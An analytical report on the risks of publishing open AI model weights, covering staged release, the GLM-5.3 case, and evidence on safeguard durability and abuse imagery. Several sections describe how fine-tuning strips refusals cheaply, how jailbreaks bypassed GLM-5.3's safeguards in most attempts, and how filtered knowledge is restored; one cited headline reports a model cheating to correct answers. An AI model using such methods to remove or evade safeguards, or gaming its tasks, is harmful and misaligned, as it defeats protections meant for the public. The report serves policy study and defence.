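Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defends some open releases without assuming that they add little risk. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, he considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He thinks releasing them would kill many people, but that the benefits would probably still outweigh the harms.

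He first estimates that open release would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year, on average, than a world where only well-guarded closed models have this ability. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take either an increase of about 0.33 points or some pandemics worse than COVID-19. He calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many competent bioterrorists there are and whether early attacks would inspire others.

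Greenblatt then asks whether the ordinary benefits of open weights could justify this. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open weights would have to raise economic output by around 0.1% to 1% more than the same model would as a hosted service. He doubts they would, so on these grounds alone he would consider release harmful.

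The risk of losing control of AI changes his mind. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected share of people killed by AI, through takeover and other causes, at perhaps 20%. Open weights could reduce these risks by letting safety researchers outside the companies fine-tune models freely, work with helpful-only versions and study the models' internals. Open weights could also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

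A rough calculation, which is not Greenblatt's, shows why this could outweigh so many deaths. Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. To offset 100,000 deaths, a year of open release would have to reduce that number by only one part in 16,000. Someone who expected a hundredth as many deaths from AI would need a reduction of one part in 160.

The calculation's conclusion is fragile because it depends on an effect as small as one part in 16,000, which nobody can measure, and open release could raise the risk of takeover instead of lowering it. Open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which Greenblatt thinks is probably bad. If this raised the risk slightly more than safety research and public awareness lowered it, open release would cause deaths now and also make a later catastrophe more likely. Greenblatt says he hasn't fully justified his view that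 the benefits are larger.

He therefore doesn't campaign for release, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also thinks people who worry mainly about takeover shouldn't campaign against releasing models at this level of capability. He wants developers to filter virology out of the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk to a half or a third. Better checks on orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk, until models can help with advanced weapons research.

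Greenblatt thinks open release would probably start to do more harm than good once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. He thinks the same, with less confidence, about models that could significantly speed up research on biological weapons. He would also oppose a release that revealed major technical advances to rivals who didn't already know them.

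He was writing about the models of 2025. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable, so releasing their weights could well be harmful by his own standards. The case for release would also be weaker at any level of capability if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, because those researchers would need open weights less.

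## The case for release in stages

A developer can start by giving a few trusted users access to a model, widen access as it learns more, and decide later whether to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues argue that the question is often which release channel suits a model, rather than whether to release it at all. The best channel can change over time, because the harm a model can do depends partly on how well other people have prepared for it. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, becomes less dangerous once people have fixed those flaws.

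Supporters of staged release accept the main argument for withholding weights, that nobody can recall them once they are published, but see it as a reason to publish them last rather than never.

### From trusted defenders to open weights

Thinking Machines, an American developer, describes its version of staged release in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company published it in July 2026, after releasing the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It wants developers to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. The evidence has to cover both the model and the readiness of the people who would have to defend against it.

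In the company's sequence, trusted defenders can send requests to the model first, so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers have the same ability. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. Thinking Machines compares it to normal practice in software security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time to fix it. Vetted defenders also get hosted fine-tuning, which lets them build better tools. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and repair flaws.

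Vetted safety researchers first get white-box access to study how the model fails. The public then gets a hosted version, where the developer can see how people try to misuse the model and can still intervene. The developer publishes the weights last, if at all.

Defenders learn by using the model, but every new user might misuse it. The developer also can't take too long over the stages, because what defenders learn from one model becomes less useful as more capable ones appear.

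Thinking Machines says the stages don't have to end in publication, and that a model too risky to publish today may become safe enough later. But it doesn't specify the most important rules: what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, which changes should halt progress, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. The company says it will publish a more detailed framework that includes stopping conditions. Until it does, two developers could follow its advice with the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. Thinking Machines also sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in one of the stages it recommends.

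### Zones and tiers

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI, published in November 2026, gives developers more guidance, with four factors for assessing an open release.

| Factor | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what rules and oversight | Every user can choose a different setting, with no central control |
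| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets the model at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without extra safeguards | The developer must also count what a strong team could add through fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand harm and recover from it | Defenders can run and adapt the model too |

The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk society can absorb. The release is unacceptable when the risk exceeds that amount. A model could therefore be too dangerous to publish in March and acceptable in September, even if nobody has altered it. The framework includes no formula for combining the factors.

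One framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model, because the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards. A yellow-zone model is tolerable only with protective measures, so the developer should release it in stages, restrict it to vetted users, or host it while considering whether to publish the weights. A model goes into the red zone if it crosses a "red line", meaning an unacceptable outcome in a field such as hacking or biological weapons. The developer then suspends the release and reassesses the model, but if the weights are already public, other people have to deal with the consequences.

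The yellow zone is the difficult one because customer checks, filters and monitoring stop working once a model's weights are published. A developer therefore can't move a model from yellow to green by improving them. The model has to lose the dangerous ability or keep its refusals when strangers train it further, or society has to become more resilient. A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time to work on one of these.

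*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a similar scheme. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. This tier is borrowed from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which lets approved researchers use sensitive health data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Developers would withhold any model they couldn't release safely, and Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never qualify for any tier.

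The proposal doesn't set numerical thresholds. It would have government AI institutes develop them, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. The tier for verified downloads looks like the weakest part of the scheme, because a single leaked copy would make the model openly available. A sandbox avoids this problem but limits what researchers can do.

### The release of GLM-5.3

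Z.AI tried staged release with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. It said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after more safety work. OpenAI had delayed an open-weight model on safety grounds in 2025. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly delayed a model's weights for safety reasons. Concordia works with Z.AI, so Wagner isn't a fully independent judge.

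Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training. This was only partly an accident. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and was surprised by how good it became at exploiting them. The card gives these scores, all from Z.AI:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
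|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (tasks completed in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* explains what the tests measure. In CyberGym, a model reads a program's source code and has to find and confirm a flaw. ExploitBench and ExploitGym go further and test whether the model can turn flaws into working attacks.

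GLM-5.3's lead over other open models at building attacks matters more than its first place on CyberGym, where it beat Fable 5 by about 10 tasks out of 1,507 on a single run, a gap that could easily be chance. Fasano and colleagues report that in September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Thinking Machines had justified publishing Inkling partly on the grounds that equally capable models were already available to download, an argument Z.AI couldn't make for GLM-5.3.

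Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. All the improvement came from post-training, and a team with Z.AI's skill and resources could in principle have done similar training. By the worst-case standard in Z.AI's framework, some of GLM-5.3's danger had therefore been public for two months. The delay mainly affected people who couldn't have produced the improvements on their own.

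#### Access before the weights

Accounts differ on who could use the model during the delay. Axios reported that Z.AI gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. But van Weelie (2026) says in *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3* that paying customers could use it from launch through Z.AI's coding subscription. Both accounts can be right if, as eWeek describes, Z.AI used a tiered system that reserved the sensitive attack features for vetted partners. Paying customers would then have had a restricted, hosted version, and the partners a fuller one.

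The partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Work with them had uncovered 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. SemiAnalysis adds that 1,097 of the flaws were of medium or high severity and that the oldest dated from 1981. Z.AI announced these results on launch day, so some defenders must have started well before the two-week delay. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.AI also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws.

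#### When the weights became public

Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from 29 August, says the company announced the download the previous evening. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), from a German site for IT professionals, also says the files appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Featherless' *GLM 5.3* (2026), a hosting company's catalogue entry, gives the date as 25 August, which may be when someone created the model's page, before the files were public.

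The licence lets almost anyone use, alter and sell the model. Companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Z.AI before offering the model as a service. This gives Z.AI some influence over large cloud companies but none over criminals, who are unlikely to seek a licence.

#### What Z.AI disclosed

Z.AI said it had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. It didn't say what result would have led it to postpone publication further or cancel it. The model card reports scores on 16 benchmarks, but no safety results or release criteria. Tse and colleagues later cited GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, in which Z.AI published the weights only after completing safety evaluations, but they didn't say which of their zones it belonged in.

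It is also hard to tell what changed in the model. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.AI said that by launch it had added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training changes the weights. Some users on Hugging Face complained that GLM-5.3 refused more often than GLM-5.2, but that could reflect work Z.AI did before August. The model card published with the weights gives the same CyberGym and ExploitBench scores that Z.AI had announced two weeks earlier, so either the extra work didn't reduce the model's hacking ability or Z.AI didn't repeat the tests.

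GLM-5.3's refusals weren't strong. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, and compared a downloadable model with hosted ones that had extra layers of protection. Even so, a failure rate of at least 64% suggests that two weeks of hardening did little to stop someone determined to misuse the model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in October the security firm Irregular found the model could carry out some multistage attacks. KIberblick concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved, and thinks the more important news was that Z.AI delayed at all.

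### Whether a short delay helps

The obvious objection is that attackers got the same model on 28 August that they would have got on 14 August, and if the model is too dangerous to publish, waiting two weeks doesn't make it safe.

Defenders can use a two-week delay to reduce the danger permanently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software and defenders fix 20 a day. If the developer publishes the model immediately, attackers have 1,000 flaws to exploit on the first day, and defenders need 50 days to fix them all. An average of 500 flaws are open over that period, for a total of 25,000 "flaw-days" of exposure. If the developer waits two weeks, defenders fix 280 flaws before attackers get the model. The remaining 720 take another 36 days to fix, which reduces the exposure by almost half, to 12,960 flaw-days.

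The result depends heavily on how quickly defenders work. If they fix only five flaws a day, the same delay cuts exposure by about 14%. Z.AI's model found 2,436 flaws, but fewer may have been repaired. Users also have to install each repair before it protects them. An attacker may need only one flaw to break into a company, in which case cutting the number available from 1,000 to 720 gives little protection.

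The delay matters less if attackers can already use the hosted version. KIberblick argues that publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 helped attackers less than the headlines implied, because even the most compressed copy takes up 217 gigabytes and anyone with the hardware to run it could have afforded a $20 subscription to a hosted model. That seems to understate the risk, because a host can refuse requests and close accounts, as KIberblick acknowledges.

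Staging is also meant to let the developer change its mind. GLM-5.3 is a poor example of this. At launch, before finishing the safety evaluation that was supposed to inform the decision, Z.AI said it would make the weights public in two weeks. It might have postponed again if the results had been alarming, but it had not publicly committed to doing so. Its plan was closer to a scheduled head start for defenders than to the evidence-based progression that Thinking Machines describes.

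A longer delay may also turn out to be pointless if a rival publishes something similar in the meantime. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic had flagged a potentially high risk of weapons misuse with Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure danger directly. GLM-5.3 was well ahead of other open models at building attacks, so Z.AI could probably have waited longer than two weeks before a competitor released a comparable model.

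Short delays also help much more against hacking than against biological weapons. A programmer can repair a software flaw in days, but defences against a new pathogen, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA and better ways to detect outbreaks, take governments and companies years to set up. A two-week head start would do almost nothing against a pathogen, and a developer following the zones of Tse and colleagues might have to keep the weights of a model that could help create one private for years.

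## Whether safety measures survive once weights are public

If people who download a model can easily remove its safety measures, publishing the mitigated model in effect publishes the unmitigated one too. Bowen and colleagues assumed that removal is easy when they ruled out open release for any model with dangerous capabilities, however well it refuses harmful requests. The evidence strongly supports this assumption for refusal training, but it is more mixed for models that never learned the dangerous material.

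### Why refusals are easy to remove

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and a small amount of extra training is usually enough to stop it refusing. Some researchers have designed fine-tuning methods to resist this. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, people can undo the current methods within minutes, using only dozens of training examples.

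Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training changes what a model will say but leaves its knowledge in place. A model that has the answer and declines gets the same reward as one that never had it, so the training does little to erase what the model learned in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Thinking Machines cites research showing that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a model's reply.

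OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b show that refusals can hide what a model is able to do. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version to comply and to do better at biology, and it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. They say most of the improvement across their biology tests came from removing refusals and from training the model to use a web browser. They also cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without lowering the model's score on graduate-level science questions.

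People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can erode a model's safety training, so a company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents may make it less safe without noticing.

Some developers try to remove the knowledge itself after training, which is called unlearning, but this has not worked much better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) write that current methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is a small adjustment of the weights. They think models don't organise what they learn in a way that lets anyone remove a single subject afterwards. One of the strongest methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. This protection quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a protected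 model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

### Worst-case tests of gpt-oss and Inkling

Because refusals protect so little, a developer that wants to publish weights has to find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and used OpenAI's most effective training methods to make it as good as they could at biology and hacking.

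In biology, they compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "high" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a web browser. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

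The hacking results were much weaker. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a program to retrieve hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Removing refusals made no difference, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, struggling with its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

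OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because of these results. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without substantially advancing it. They kept the fine-tuned weights private and described their training only in general terms to avoid giving attackers instructions.

Their comparison probably overstates the risk gpt-oss added, because they didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which may have been more dangerous than their scores suggested. But their "worst case" is only the worst result they managed to produce, and it may underestimate what an attacker could get out of gpt-oss. Their training data was fairly small, their software tools were simple, and they didn't try putting back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

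It also goes out of date quickly. If gpt-oss was bad at hacking because it was bad at long tasks in general, better general models will not share the weakness. GLM-5.3, published a year later, could turn some software flaws into working attacks. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach the "high" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

Thinking Machines ran a narrower test before releasing its Inkling models in 2026. It fine-tuned helpful-only versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions provided no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. FAR.AI tested Inkling for the same dangers and found no capability that would meaningfully increase the risk beyond what open models already posed. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing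 the weights was unlikely to add material risk, and released both models.

Thinking Machines gives no scores in its account, so outsiders can't check the comparison or tell how close the models came to a worrying level. It also describes training the models to comply, but not to be better at biology or hacking, as OpenAI had done. A capable attacker would do both. The Inkling result is decent evidence about what happens when someone only removes the refusals, but much weaker evidence about what a determined team with its own data could do. Thinking Machines has published the ordinary weights, and doesn't mention publishing the helpful-only versions.

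### "Deep Ignorance"

Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data should last longer than refusal training, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested how hard that is.

The researchers built a two-stage filter. First, they used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on biology relevant to weapons, and searched the training data for documents containing two or more of those terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and needed no further review. The researchers then used a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, to select which of the remaining documents to remove.

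The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of documents there. The researchers preferred removing harmless text to missing dangerous text.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered versions of the same data. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions meant as a harmless proxy for it. Someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would get 46% right, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder version of the test in which the model doesn't see the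 options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

Filtering did not appear to reduce the models' ordinary abilities outside biology, since they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

O'Brien and colleagues' main result is that the filtered models resisted tampering more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. They tested this by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had defeated the safeguards in the circuit-breaking models, didn't bring back any of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

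Ten times more training still costs an attacker little money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take the 10,000 steps as roughly what is needed to restore the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the amount of training is small, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good material to train on. The WMDP questions and documents cost their creators over $200,000, and a collection of dangerous material might be much harder to assemble. That seems plausible for knowledge scattered across specialist papers or known only to a few experts, but it offers no protection when the data is already in a public database.

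#### When the text is in the prompt

Filtering gave no protection when the prompt supplied the relevant information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models, which had no stored knowledge of the subject, answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breaking were much worse at using the supplied text, so the two methods complement each other. But fine-tuning combined with text in the prompt got past every defence the researchers tried.

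O'Brien and colleagues think this matters less than it might seem, because a person who can find the relevant text can read it without a model's help. That is reasonable for a single abstract, but less reassuring for current models, which can find many papers and work out how to combine them.

Training models on false information about biological threats worked no better than filtering, and often increased the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

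The team published its models, its filtering and testing code, and its training data. It withheld the documents the filter had removed because they would be a convenient collection for anyone wanting to undo the filtering.

#### Larger models and weaker filters

Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better as models get larger, which matters because a model with 6.9 billion weights is small by current standards. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights, removing either individual tokens or whole documents from the training data. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training computation, and the document-filtered model with about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from two sets of medical exams and lost nothing noticeable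 in other subjects.

OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and roughly halved the data from several other biology sources, but the model did about as well at biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without the halving. The two models may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that reducing the training data on a subject has little effect unless the developer removes nearly all of it.

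### Biological models

Developers of specialised biological models have relied on filtering more than anyone else. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, much as a language model is trained on text. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports that the training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. The team published the weights, the code and the remaining data. Their own checks showed that the exclusion had worked as intended. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the DNA of the missing viruses, and its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses functioned.

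Two teams then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight version on viruses that infect humans. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the fine-tuned model predicted the effects of mutations. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) used 110 viral genomes for fine-tuning and tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies, although it had never been trained on that virus.

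| Test | Evo 2 as released | After fine-tuning | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations in human viruses (0 = no correlation, 1 = perfect) | 0.034 | 0.164 | Similar, for a protein model trained without filtering |
| Mutations that escape antibodies (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) | About 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.8, for a tool built for the task |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the results were still modest. Wei and colleagues say their findings don't show that Evo 2 is a real-world threat. Someone who wanted to predict antibody escape would do better with the existing specialised tool.

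The gap closed fastest for viruses closely related to the ones in the fine-tuning data. After less than an hour on one high-end chip, the model predicted a species it hadn't seen about as well as harmless DNA from its original training. Wei and colleagues then held out an entire genus, a broader group of related species. In one case, 1,000 fine-tuning steps reduced the model's prediction error by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. A developer therefore achieves very little by excluding one dangerous species but keeping its close relatives.

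Some of the knowledge may already have been in Evo 2 before fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues trained a simple statistical tool on the internal calculations of the model without fine-tuning, and it predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as the fine-tuned version had. But the same tool did about two-thirds as well on a general language model that had never been trained on DNA, so much of its success may not depend on what Evo 2 had learned about viruses.

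Neither team had a version of Evo 2 trained on the missing viruses, so they couldn't tell how much ability the exclusion had removed. Maiwald and colleagues solved this by training their own protein models, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins.

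Reversing the filter was cheap for models of every size. Fine-tuning the largest model on the excluded proteins cost between $47 and $79 and restored its ability to predict viral sequences. Most of the relevant sequences are already public, so an attacker wouldn't have the difficulty obtaining data that O'Brien and colleagues counted on.

The cost of reversing the filter does rise with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. In their figures, the computing needed for recovery rose between 32 and 83 times as models grew 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion weights. If that trend continued to a trillion weights, reversing the filter would cost roughly $40,000 to $400,000. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and nobody knows whether large language models would follow the same curve. But even the higher figure is below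 the budget Wallace and colleagues gave their hypothetical attacker. The think tank GovAI seems right to say, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, that filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them.

Maiwald and colleagues think developers may also need to restrict access to the models or the data. Their models learned little about a family of viruses unless its sequences were in the training data, so restricting new and unusually dangerous data could be useful, though it would be too late to restrict sequences that anyone can already download.

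All three teams had to decide whether to publish their own methods. Black and colleagues removed some details from their paper and share their code only on request. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their weights, filtered data and fine-tuning code. Wei and colleagues decided publication was safe because the data and software they used were already public.

### What has to happen before release

Filtering works only if the developer does it before pretraining, which can be months before anyone knows what the finished model can do. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability later would have to pay to train the model again or withhold the weights. Worst-case testing also has to come before release, since its main purpose is to inform a decision that nobody can reverse. The UK AI Security Institute considers data filtering and audits with full access to the model two of the most important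 measures for open weights. Some of its staff helped write "Deep Ignorance", so its endorsement of filtering isn't independent, but the tests described here also support filtering.

Refusal training is still worth doing because it stops people who ask a harmful question on impulse and wouldn't look for an altered copy. But a developer can't rely on it when deciding whether a model is safe to publish.

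A newer method might let developers train one model instead of separate ones for the public and for trusted users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added removable modules to a model and trained it to store its knowledge of certain subjects in them. A developer could keep the virology module for approved scientists and publish the model without it. In models of up to 5 billion weights, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the training data, and the lost ability was harder to restore by fine-tuning than it was after unlearning.

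Whether any of this could work for hacking is much less certain. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering can suppress precise facts that come from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Thinking Machines similarly argues that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific experimental results that a model can't easily work out for itself. It also admits that a capable enough model might re-derive what the developer removed.

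Hacking depends on some specific knowledge, such as how known attacks work, but much of it is ordinary programming, patience and problem-solving. A developer can't remove these general skills without ruining the model for legitimate programmers. The gpt-oss tests support the view that hacking relies heavily on such skills, since the model failed mostly for lack of them and extra training in hacking barely helped. As models get better at long programming tasks, they are likely to get better at hacking too.

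Roland and colleagues did manage to isolate cybersecurity, among other subjects, in a module. GLM-5.3's hacking skill also came partly from deliberate training, so a developer that skips such training can probably publish a less dangerous model. But the models Roland and colleagues tested were far smaller than those that can now build sophisticated attacks, and a skilled team that downloads the weights can supply the missing training itself. For now, filtering looks like a useful precaution against biological weapons but a poor one against hacking. A developer worried about hacking has to rely mainly on testing the model's worst-case capabilities, giving defenders time to prepare, or keeping the weights private.

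## What harms have followed

People who download a model's weights can usually remove its refusals, but that does not show how often they do so or what damage results. Investigations record events with real victims, tests measure what a model can do in a controlled setting, and forecasts estimate what people might do with it later. People arguing about open weights often treat a high score on a hacking test, or a worrying forecast, as if it were a crime that had already happened.

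Public weights matter when they let someone do harm that a model's host would have refused to help with, noticed or stopped. In other cases where someone has used AI to do harm, public weights may have made no difference, since the person may have used a hosted model or could easily have switched to one.

### Sexual abuse imagery

The best-documented harm is probably child sexual abuse imagery from open image generators. One concern is their training data. LAION-5B was a public index of more than five billion online images and their captions. Developers used parts of it to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. Fortune (2023) reported that Stability AI, the London company that makes Stable Diffusion, had helped shape the dataset.

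Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse images, partly by comparing it with digital fingerprints of images already known to investigators. He found many hundreds of known images, and outside organisations verified others. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reports a total of more than 3,000 suspected images, about a third of them confirmed.

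It is unclear how much these images contributed to what the models could do. A thousand images in five billion is one in five million. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity with legal permission to examine such material, explains in *Harm without limits* (2026) that a model can combine things it has learned separately. So removing only the illegal images probably would not have been enough, and developers might have had to filter out lawful sexual images too.

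LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that LAION published a cleaned version eight months later, after working with Stanford researchers and anti-abuse organisations. The cleaned version helps developers who train new models, but it doesn't change models already trained on the old data. *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) names Stable Diffusion 1.5 as one of these. People who had downloaded version 1.5 could keep using it, whatever developers improved in later versions.

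#### The IWF's figures

The IWF has counted AI-generated abuse material since 2023. The table combines figures from several of its publications. The 2024 figures marked "about" are calculated from the 14% rise the IWF reported in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

| Material the IWF identified | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | No figure |
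| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | No figure |
| Still images | About 7,000 | 4,512 | 6,310 |

The half-year figure comes from *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). As InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) notes, it covers only still images, so it should not be compared with the 2025 figure of 8,029 images and videos.

If the IWF counted in the same way each year, the growth in 2025 came entirely from video, while the number of still images fell by more than a third. In 2026, still images rose to nearly three times the 2025 average rate. Changes from year to year may also partly reflect where analysts looked. AI material remains a small share of all the abuse imagery the IWF deals with, but it is often more extreme. In 2025, the IWF put 65% of AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

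Children are also reporting more fake images of themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) says a British service for removing such images received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

#### The role of public weights

Public weights clearly contributed to this harm. IWF analysts describe open-source models as offenders' "tool of choice", because they run on a person's own computer without moderation or monitoring. A developer loses these controls when it publishes weights. Some offenders' forums advise members not to use hosted models, and some ban people who try, because they worry that a company could keep records and identify them.

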